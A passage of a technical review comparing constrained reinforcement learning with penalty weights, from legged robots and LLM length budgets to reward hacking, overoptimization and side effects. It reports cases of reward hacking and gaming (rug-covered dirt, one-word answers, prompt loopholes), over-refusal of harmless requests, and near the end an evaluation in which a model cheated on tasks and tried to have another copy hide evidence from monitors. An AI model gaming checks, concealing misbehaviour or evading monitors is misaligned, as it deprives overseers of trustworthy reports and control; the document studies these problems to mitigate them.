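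Constrained training still required some tuning through trial runs, because the researchers set two of the thresholds, for slipping and for uncommanded body motion, after looking at training logs. They used the same value of *t* for every robot, and the same value for how far to loosen a broken limit. Multiplying either value by ten made Raibo's uncommanded body motion average about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

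### Later robot studies

Weighted sums of reward terms remain common. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, still lists a separate weight for every reward term, with magnitudes from 1 down to 0.0001 or smaller. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), which builds the objective for a robot's standing-up motion out of constraints, suggests that much of the trial and error in reward tuning goes unreported. If so, published results understate the effort that hand-written rewards require.

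*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but adjusts it automatically, shifting weight from the main reward to the penalties as the robot approaches a limit and back when the robot is safe. In simulation, performance ranged from comparable to 100% higher than with the benchmark's default reward functions, and torque use and tilting were 60% lower. A real four-legged robot also learned to walk within an hour without falling. The default rewards are a weak baseline, though, because nobody had tuned them for these limits.

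In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to cross rough ground, with constraints on its joints' torque, speed and acceleration, its body tilt, and how quickly its joint commands could change. As in Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, larger violations were more likely to end the episode. The reward combined a term for following commands with a penalty on mechanical power.

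The experiments included a conventional hand-written reward and the same limits applied as fixed penalties on the amount of each violation. Another version added constraints on gait, such as how long each foot stays in the air.

| Training | Terrain level reached | Energy use | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hand-written reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Power penalty, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
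| Power penalty, limits as fixed penalties | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Power penalty, limits as constraints | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Power penalty, constraints on limits and gait | 2.7 | 0.43 | 0.9% |

Energy use is the joints' mechanical work divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance walked. The violation rate is for the combination of limit and joint that the robot violated most often.

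Kordos and colleagues emphasise that their method uses 56% less energy than the conventional reward and breaks limits 96% less often. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on constraints, since the version with fixed penalties already achieves 83% of the energy saving and 89% of the drop in violations. Both versions benefit from the simplified reward and the added power penalty. Constraints cut the violations that remain with fixed penalties by about three quarters.

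The researchers did little tuning of the fixed penalties. They tried one common weight for all the limits, with values of 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot. They trained three policies with each weight and twelve with the constrained method. Separate weights for each limit might have narrowed the gap, but finding them would have taken longer. The constrained method also has settings to choose, including a maximum termination probability for each limit.

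The last row shows a drawback of the gait bounds that succeeded earlier. Adding them increased energy use by half and limited the robot to easier terrain. A gait bound is useful when the designer wants a particular gait. Kim's group, for instance, switched a robot from trotting to bounding by changing one constraint. If the designer only wants the robot to walk well, the bound may rule out the best gait.

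### A token budget for a language model

Language models trained to solve mathematics problems often write very long answers, which are slow and expensive to produce. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise accuracy while keeping the average length within a budget of *B* tokens:

maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*L*] ≤ *B*

Here *r* is the task reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the length of the answer. During training, each answer receives

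*r* − λ max(0, (*L* − *B*) / *B*)

The multiplier λ changes by a step size times (average length / *B* − 1). With a budget *B* of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.5, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets 1, and a wrong one of that length gets 0. λ is capped at the value where a correct answer of maximum length gets no more than a wrong answer within the budget. If training cuts off answers at 4,000 tokens, that cap is 1.

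The standard Lagrangian has no "max", so it gives extra reward to answers far below the budget. When the researchers tried this on a small mathematics model, its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and its accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before recovering. Removing the extra reward prevents the collapse but slightly changes the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this change lowers accuracy by at most *B* divided by the maximum length. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, that is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are more informative than the guarantee.

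The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Reinforcement learning without a length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty (Efficient-Reasoning) | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Reward for staying under a target length (L1-Max) | 45.4% | 2,231 |
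| Repeated pruning of long answers (ThinkPrune) | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

Even training without a length penalty shortened the answers by a third, probably because it cut them off at about 4,000 tokens. LACONIC was more accurate than every other trained version, and only L1-Max wrote shorter answers. On a second model of the same size, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, LACONIC had the highest accuracy of the trained versions and the shortest answers, but it was only 0.1 points more accurate than training without a length penalty.

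These rivals differ from LACONIC in more than the penalty. A closer comparison keeps everything else the same and fixes λ. With a budget of 1,000, the results were:

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted during training | 47.1% | 1,643 |

A search over three fixed weights is small, and a weight between 0.01 and 0.05 would probably give about 1,640 tokens. But linear interpolation between the results at those two weights suggests an accuracy of only about 42% at that length, so better tuning of a fixed weight might not be enough.

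The training algorithm may explain part of this gap. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers to a question are correct and some exceed the budget, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight, λ. A weight of 0.001 then pushes the model towards shorter answers as hard as a weight of 0.05. An adjustable multiplier can fall to exactly zero once the average length is within the budget, which removes this pressure.

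### Budgets on new problems

Liu and colleagues report that average length stayed close to the budget during training. On the four benchmarks, however, it exceeded the budget every time:

| Budget | Average tokens on benchmarks | Excess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.1% |

A larger model with 8 billion parameters came closer, averaging 1,096 tokens with a budget of 1,000. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower than when it was trained without a length penalty.

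The excess has two likely causes. One is that the constraint applies to the mix of problems used in training. The model with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on one benchmark and 3,976 on another, a set of hard competition problems. A mix with more hard problems therefore has a higher average, even if the model behaves the same on each problem.

The other is that the tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. If 2% of answers run on until they are cut off, they add 80 tokens to the average when the limit is 4,000 and 640 when it is 32,000. The average length measured during training at the lower limit therefore leaves out most of these extra tokens.

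A company that needed an average of 2,000 tokens on these benchmarks would have to train with a budget between 1,000 and 1,500. Finding the right budget might take several training runs, the kind of search that stating a budget was supposed to avoid. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constraints met on training data may fail on new data. They reply, correctly, that penalties have the same problem, so a designer using either method should measure the attribute on realistic inputs before relying on it.

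The other settings caused fewer problems. With a budget of 1,500, when the multiplier's step size changed tenfold, average length stayed between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens and accuracy between 47.6% and 48.3%. The designer also chooses the multiplier's ceiling and the maximum answer length. Training was 19% faster than without the length penalty because the model wrote fewer tokens.

### What a limit on a harm score means

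*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the same idea to harmful answers. One learned model scores an answer's helpfulness and another scores its harmfulness. Training maximises the average helpfulness score while a multiplier keeps the average harm score at or below a threshold, such as 0. Ramirez and colleagues cite this work as an example of multiplier methods used at scale. Liu and colleagues mention two 2025 papers that constrain other properties of language models, one to shorten a model's reasoning and the other to limit how far each training update moves the policy.

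"Harm score at most 0" is a much less definite bound than "at most 2,000 tokens". Anyone using the same tokenizer will get the same token count, whereas a harm score depends on the examples used to train the scoring model and on the people who judged them.

The position of zero may also be arbitrary. If the scoring model learns only from comparisons, as in Guan and colleagues' method for rating a robot's movement, adding 5 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone can't determine which answers should score below 0. Training can fix this by also using labels that mark individual answers as harmful or harmless, and pushing the two groups' scores to opposite sides of zero. Zero then marks only the boundary that this model learned from these labels.

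The scale of the scores causes a further problem because the constraint limits their average. Suppose nine answers score −1 and one very harmful answer scores 9. The average is 0, so the policy passes despite the harmful answer. If another scoring model ranks the answers in the same order but gives the harmful one 18, the average is 0.9 and the policy fails. An average token limit also lets short answers offset long ones, but token counts have a fixed scale.

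An indicator cost would make the limit easier to interpret, for example by allowing at most 1% of answers to score above 0. The scoring model's errors would still distort that share, and training may produce harmful answers that the model scores as harmless.

### Steering without a bound

A study of text games shows what designers can do when they have no threshold. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 games in which players choose from written options, with labels for options that involve, for example, killing, deception or gaining power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents to score points and then changed their choices without retraining them. Classifiers predict which options have an unwanted attribute, and the agent picks each option with probability

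(1 − α) × (probability from the trained agent) + α × (probability from the classifiers)

If the trained agent would choose to kill with probability 90% and the classifiers give that option 10%, then α = 0.5 lowers the probability to 50% and α = 0.75 to 30%.

The table gives average results on ten games. The figures for killing and deception are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. The steered agents' points are averages over agents steered by different attributes.

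| Agent | Game points | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with a fixed harm penalty | 27.7 | 102 | 98 |

Raising α reduces both violations and points, and at α = 1 the agent plays no better than one that chooses at random. The agent trained with a fixed penalty kept 93% of the points and killed about as often as the agent steered with α = 0.5. Steering therefore gives up a lot of points to reduce killing in these games, but a designer can change the attribute or the amount of steering at any time without training a new agent.

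No value of α corresponds to a limit such as "kill in at most 1% of games". To meet such a limit, the designer would have to try several values and count the killings, as with a penalty weight. Each trial takes much less computation than with a penalty weight because it requires only playing the games, but a value that works in ten games may not work in an eleventh. Mujtaba and colleagues present the method as a way to explore trade-offs, and it suits a designer who wants to see the options before choosing a threshold.

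### Conditions that favour each approach

Constraints did best when the limits came from outside the training process, as motor ratings do, and when engineers moved to a new robot. The new robot's specifications list its joint limits, but engineers would have to retune reward weights by hand. Constraints also have an advantage when several bounds interact. In the Arena, Roy and colleagues' grid search found no combination of three fixed weights that worked.

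Hand-tuned weights performed about as well as constraints when engineers had time to tune them for one robot that they didn't plan to change, as with Raibo. They performed nearly as well when the rest of the reward was well designed. The Go2 results suggest that a team with a working reward function may gain more from removing unnecessary terms than from switching to constraints.

None of these studies gives both methods the same fixed number of tuning runs. Ramirez and colleagues came closest by trying the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes, but they tested a classifier. A similar test on a walking robot could allow each method 20 training runs, including those used to choose thresholds, and then measure every bounded attribute on terrain not used to tune either method.

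## Meeting the bound and missing the point

A policy can keep every measured attribute within its limit and still fail to do what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward that an agent can game. Whether it helps depends on what the bounded attributes measure and what the agent maximises within the bounds.

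### What counts as specification gaming

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards. The true reward reflects what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent receives in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

Moving from policy B to policy A then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

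In their example, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (true return 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true return 2), so it is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

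This safety does not extend to random policies. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans the attic on 90% of days and the kitchen every day has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true return is higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule for any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it contains some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because they also form a set with volume.

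The set of feasible policies in a constrained problem usually has volume too. If some policy meets every limit with some margin, small changes to its behaviour keep it within the limits. The theorem therefore applies to the feasible policies as well, so a main reward that ranks them even slightly wrongly is still hackable.

A bound can still limit the damage. If the owner requires a clean kitchen on at least 80% of days, the robot can neglect it on at most one day in five, so the owner loses at most 0.2 a day from the missing term. A requirement of 100% would eliminate this loss, because the feasible policies would then differ only in the rooms that the proxy rewards correctly.

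A proxy can be hackable without training finding the bad policy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, and training is unlikely to find those. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't also solve climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a narrower one. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, in the sense that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition, the proxy is then hackable if

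true return of the best policy for the proxy < true return of the reference policy

A designer who accidentally trained on the negative of the true reward would also get a terrible policy, but that would be an ordinary mistake, because the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy.

Gaming is easy to confuse with two other outcomes:

| Outcome | Score on the objective | The designer's purpose |
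|---|---|---|
| Poor training | low | not achieved |
| Specification gaming | high | not achieved |
| Honest trade-off | high | achieved, at a price the designer accepts |

The game character that met five bounds but never reached its goal was poorly trained, since other policies met the same bounds and earned a higher return. The parcel robot, by contrast, takes the slow route on 80% of trips because its designer asked it to give up speed for fewer wet crossings.

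The claim that constraints prevent gaming assumes that the software measures each attribute correctly, that the listed bounds capture the purpose, and that the main reward is sound. Recent experiments show what happens when each assumption fails.

### Hiding dirt from a sensor

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a test in which the sensor is wrong by design. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a covered cell counts as clean. The true reward is 1 for each unit that reaches the bin.

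Osei first trained an agent for 500 episodes with increases in the sensor's count as the reward. The agent put rugs over two of the four dirty cells and delivered nothing to the bin. Covering dirt and picking it up both raise the count by one immediately, but a robot that picks dirt up has to visit the bin before it can pick up any more, and it gets no reward for that visit.

Osei describes the agent's proxy reward as near-maximal, which makes the agent sound more capable than it was. The sensor counts 20 clean cells, of a maximum 24, before the robot does anything. The agent gamed the sensor but left half of the easy points uncollected.

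The remedy is a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a further cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. There are four things that can happen to a unit of dirt:

| Outcome | Sensor gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

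In every row, the sensor gain equals the true reward plus the cost. Over a whole episode, therefore,

proxy total = true total + cost total

During training, Osei subtracted 2 points per unit of cost. Leaving aside discounting and some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin, the agent's total was

proxy − 2 × cost = true − cost

so a delivered unit earned 1 point and a hidden unit lost 1. A weight of exactly 1 would have reproduced the true reward, while at a weight of 0.5 hiding a unit would still have earned half a point. The agent never received the true reward directly, but the cost function supplied the missing information.

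The agent trained with the cost used no rugs and delivered two of the four units. Its totals were 3 for the proxy, 2 for the true reward and 1 for the cost. Because it used no rugs, a cost of 1 means the robot ended the episode with a unit it had not delivered, although Osei writes that this behaviour had disappeared. The paper also reports a final sensor count of 23 for both agents, which doesn't fit gains of 2 and 3 from the same starting count.

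It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cost. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's, so the demonstrations were clearly important. Osei reports no agent that had them without the cost. All the training used a single map. The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout and there was no threshold, so the experiment tests a fixed penalty weight more than a constraint.

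Osei derives a guarantee for a version with a real constraint. If the software stops the agent from exceeding a cost of K in any episode, then

true total ≥ proxy total − K

This holds with certainty, but only if the cost includes every way of fooling the sensor. If the sensor also read a cell as clean whenever the robot stood on it, the robot could gain a point by parking on a dirty cell. The true reward and the cost would both be 0, so the guarantee would fail at K = 0. Osei knew about the rugs before writing the cost function, but a designer who discovers an exploit only after deployment would not have included it in the cost.

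### One-word answers

A bound can also have little to do with the task even when it is measured perfectly. Language models often learn to follow instructions from constraints that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. In IFTrain, a common training set of this kind, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The program never checks whether the answer does what the user asked.

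*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the maximum score. By the end, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8.

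Viewed as a constrained problem, this reward consists only of bounds, with no main objective for doing the task. Many of the bounds are easier to meet with a short answer, so training shortened the answers.

Goldstein and colleagues built another training set, LIFT-Train, in which the reward also depends on doing the task. The model has to write a document on a given topic, usually from an outline. Besides the checkable constraints, the document has to meet content requirements, such as explaining how a tournament began. A second language model judges whether the relevant section meets them. With this reward, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words.

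Part of that difference in length comes from the prompts, since LIFT-Train's are requests for whole documents and IFTrain's are requests people made to chatbots. The researchers therefore also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain. Training on this version didn't lead to very short answers either, although its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

Training had little effect on two outside benchmarks. IFTrain lowered the model's scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, and LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. LIFT-Train raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark by 39.9 points, but that benchmark and the training use the same scoring function.

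The judge is a weak point. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 examples. It accepted 221 of the 227 sections that met their requirement, but also 45 of the 78 that did not. At those rates, a model that met half of its content requirements would appear to meet

0.5 × 221/227 + 0.5 × 45/78 ≈ 78%

of them. This is only a rough figure, because the examples were not a random sample. Still, a reward that accepts more than half of the failures leaves plenty of room for gaming. Adding content to the reward stopped the model from ignoring the task, but it replaced an exact measurement with an unreliable one.

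### A loophole in the main reward

Bounds help little when the main reward is easy to exploit. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to 0 after two. A token budget would not have prevented this, because an answer that uses a loophole can be short.

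Deng and colleagues restrict the training updates instead of the model's behaviour. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. In later training, they keep only the part of each update that lies in those directions. With five directions, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes.

The researchers call this study preliminary and claim only to delay the exploit. The model showed no sign of the exploit for the first 200 steps with five or ten directions, and for at least the first 400 with one. The method also requires examples that the designer knows are clean, which may be hard to find when nobody has noticed the loophole.

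### Loopholes in the bounds themselves

Stating a requirement as a bound creates some opportunities for gaming that a plain reward does not have.

If the bound limits an average, the agent can confine its violations to rare episodes, as in the lava example. Training will tend to put them where they increase reward the most. Suppose a chatbot may give harmful answers to at most 1% of prompts, and 0.8% of prompts ask for help with fraud. A policy that helps every fraudster and refuses all other harmful requests is within the limit. If helpfulness ratings are highest when the chatbot does what people ask, this may even be the highest-rated policy within the limit.

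Safe RLHF can fail this way because it limits a chatbot's average harm score across prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint. One requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. A simpler precaution is to set a separate limit for each kind of request, though this covers only the kinds the designer thinks of.

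An agent also has no reason to stay further below a limit than it must. If a care robot works faster when it presses harder, it may learn to press with 49 newtons under a limit of 50, even on patients for whom 10 would be enough. Policies this close to the limit are hard to test. If the limit is touching lava in 1% of episodes, a policy that does so in 1.2% has about a 35% chance of passing a test of 1,000 independent episodes, by touching lava in 10 or fewer. A team that tests 20 such policies can expect about seven to pass. If it then deploys the passing policy with the highest return, that policy will break the limit. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would catch this about two times in three.

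An agent can satisfy most upper bounds by doing nothing. Osei's guarantee, for example, holds for a robot that never moves. The usual protection is to add a lower bound on task performance, like Roy and colleagues' success constraint.

An agent can also meet a bound on a rate by doing more of something harmless. A character that spends 3 of its 100 steps in lava has a rate of 3%. If it then stands on dry ground for another 200 steps, the rate drops to 1%, even though it spent just as many steps in lava. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much reward the agent loses by waiting. A limit on lava steps per completed task removes the incentive, since waiting doesn't complete any tasks.

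Finally, the agent can influence the detector. Osei's rugs are one example, and Skalse and colleagues mention a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. When an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, researchers call it reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking.

A detector that was checked before training can become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose it has no false alarms and at first misses half of all violations. If the agent learns to behave in ways that cause the detector to miss 90%, a measured violation rate of 1% will mean a true rate of 10% instead of 2%. A multiplier won't correct this, because it responds only to the measured rate. Designers therefore need to check the detector again on the trained agent's behaviour, preferably against a sensor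 or human rating that was not used in training.

### Capping a proxy

Constraints can also counter gaming directly, by stopping training from optimising a proxy too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem with reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings of text. They used a "gold-standard" model in place of human raters and trained a proxy model on its labels. Optimising the proxy too much can lower the gold-standard score.

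*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) addresses overoptimization by finding the value at which a proxy stops tracking quality, called its proxy point, and holding the proxy there. In an invented example, quality is *s*(2 − *s*), where *s* is the proxy score, so quality rises until *s* reaches 1 and then falls. Training that stops at 1 gives a quality of 1, while training that pushes *s* to 1.8 gives only 0.36.

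Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One proxy measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either proxy, the quality of the text first rose and then fell. Because the proxies are correlated, capping each at the value where quality peaked for that proxy alone would have missed the best combination of the two.

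One version of their method keeps the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding each proxy at its target. Each proxy has an adjustable multiplier that can become negative, which rewards the model for lowering a score that stays too high. Another version requires only that each score reach its target. Its multipliers can't go below zero, so when raising one score also pushes the other past its target, the model isn't rewarded for bringing the second score back down.

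The method needs a measure of true quality to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic measures of the text, which is cheaper than human ratings but is itself a proxy. They report that their method improved this average, which is encouraging but not surprising, since they chose the targets to maximise it. They also describe a way to search for the targets within a single training run, though this still requires computing the quality measure from time to time.

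*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model based on a language model. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The later researchers found that this left the multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraints, so they clipped the multipliers at −1 and 1 instead.

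A cap limits how high a score can go but not how the model reaches it. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in quality if one reached it with good answers and the other with a trick.

### Limiting the suspicious part of a reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to separate the tricks from the rest of the reward. They start with a language model that has already been trained on a reward model and may have learned to exploit it. Their method has four steps:

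1. Compare the model's answers with those it gave before this training, and fit a new reward function that explains the difference.
2. Split the new reward into many small features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score.
3. Find the features that contribute unusually much to the score on known examples of gaming. These features form the "hacking" part of the reward, and the others form the "clean" part.
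4. Train the model again to maximise the clean part, while keeping the average of the hacking part below a limit.

The limit is typically 10% to 20% of the hacking part's original average, and an adjustable multiplier enforces it. In one test on a model that wrote overly long answers, the suspicious features included padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats.

Beigi and colleagues compared the constraint with simpler uses of the same features. In the table, the first two results columns come from a test with a known true reward, and the last comes from a test of excessive caution.

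| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Best rival method (InfoRM) | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part, fixed penalty on hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part, limit on hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The fixed penalty did about as well as the constraint, so most of the benefit comes from identifying the features. With the constraint, the designer has to choose a limit instead of a penalty weight. A limit such as "15% of the original hacking score" has no meaning outside this procedure, so people outside the project can't judge it.

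The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of gaming it is meant to fix. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it less useful against exploits nobody has anticipated, and that it repairs a model only after the flawed training is over.

### Cheating and the measured ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming can also make an attribute's value unclear. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one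 task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depends on how the evaluators score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

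METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If a rule required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold in the first row and above it in the other two. The people who write such a rule would have to specify how to score cheating as well as the number of hours.

A bound on cheating itself, such as at most 1% of attempts, would in practice limit only detected cheating, which a model can reduce either by cheating less or by hiding it better. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. It also approves of OpenAI's decision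 not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has become more honest or just better at avoiding the monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

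## Harm to what no bound mentions

An agent can stay within every bound and still cause side effects by harming something that neither the reward nor the bounds cover. Unlike specification gaming, this can happen even when the agent achieves its objective as the designer intended. The parcel robot would be gaming its objective if it triggered the delivery sensor without handing over a parcel. But it could also deliver every parcel on time and still block a fire door while waiting between trips, which would be a side effect.

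*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired effects, beyond the intended ones, that the agent's model leaves out. It calls a side effect avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. Blocking the fire door is avoidable if the robot can wait somewhere else. An earlier survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), says that users may accept a side effect once they learn it is unavoidable, and that this is not an alignment problem.

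Side effects are easy to miss when the task succeeds, because the user may be reassured by the result and not look for damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which studies language models that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent does what the user asked but also causes harm, such as deleting unrelated files.

### A bound that moves the harm

A bound on one attribute can cause a side effect. Suppose the parcel robot's slow route leads through a crowded corridor, where the robot bumps into someone on one trip in ten, while nobody is in the way on the fast route. A bound that makes the robot take the slow route would then cause collisions.

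| Objective | Wet-floor crossings per 100 trips | People bumped per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward only | 100 | 0 |
| Bound of 20% on crossings | 20 | 8 |
| Penalty weight of 5 per crossing | 0 | 10 |

The bound does what the safety officer asked for, but the robot bumps into more people as the bound gets tighter. A hand-written penalty has the same effect. If the officer adds a second bound of at most two bumps per 100 trips, the robot has to take the fast route on at least 80% of trips to meet it, and no policy can meet both bounds. The conflict existed from the start, but it becomes visible only when someone bounds both attributes.

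The 2020 survey describes a real case of this kind. A vehicle avoided hitting obstacles, as its users wanted, but it lacked the knowledge that it could scare birds off the road by edging forward. The developers later added that knowledge.

### Why a list of bounds is never complete

The designer can bound more attributes, but has to think of each one in advance, find a way to measure it and choose a threshold. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. Each action can have many effects, so it is impractical to penalise all the bad ones explicitly.

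This argument is strongest for agents that work in varied surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accept in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that explicit lists can be enough for a narrow set of environments. A robot that works in only one warehouse may need a list of 20 items, and its owner can extend the list after each incident, provided no incident is too serious.

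Another option is to list what the agent may change and forbid everything else. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that works this way. The agent first looks for a policy that leaves alone every feature it isn't sure it may change. If there is none, it asks a person which features it may change. If the designer forgets to list something, the agent asks an unnecessary question instead of causing damage. However, the method needs a description of the world in separate features, and it can't protect a feature that the description leaves out.

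A more general approach is to measure how much the agent changes the world overall and limit that. The designer then doesn't have to name the jar, the fire door or the paintwork. But it is hard to find a measure that is low for harmless work and high for damage.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. They first define how easily the agent can get from one state of the world, *x*, to another, *y*:

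reach(*x*, *y*) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. They then compare the current state with a baseline, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

impact = average over all states *s* of max(0, reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*))

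At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus β times the impact, where β is a weight that the designer chooses.

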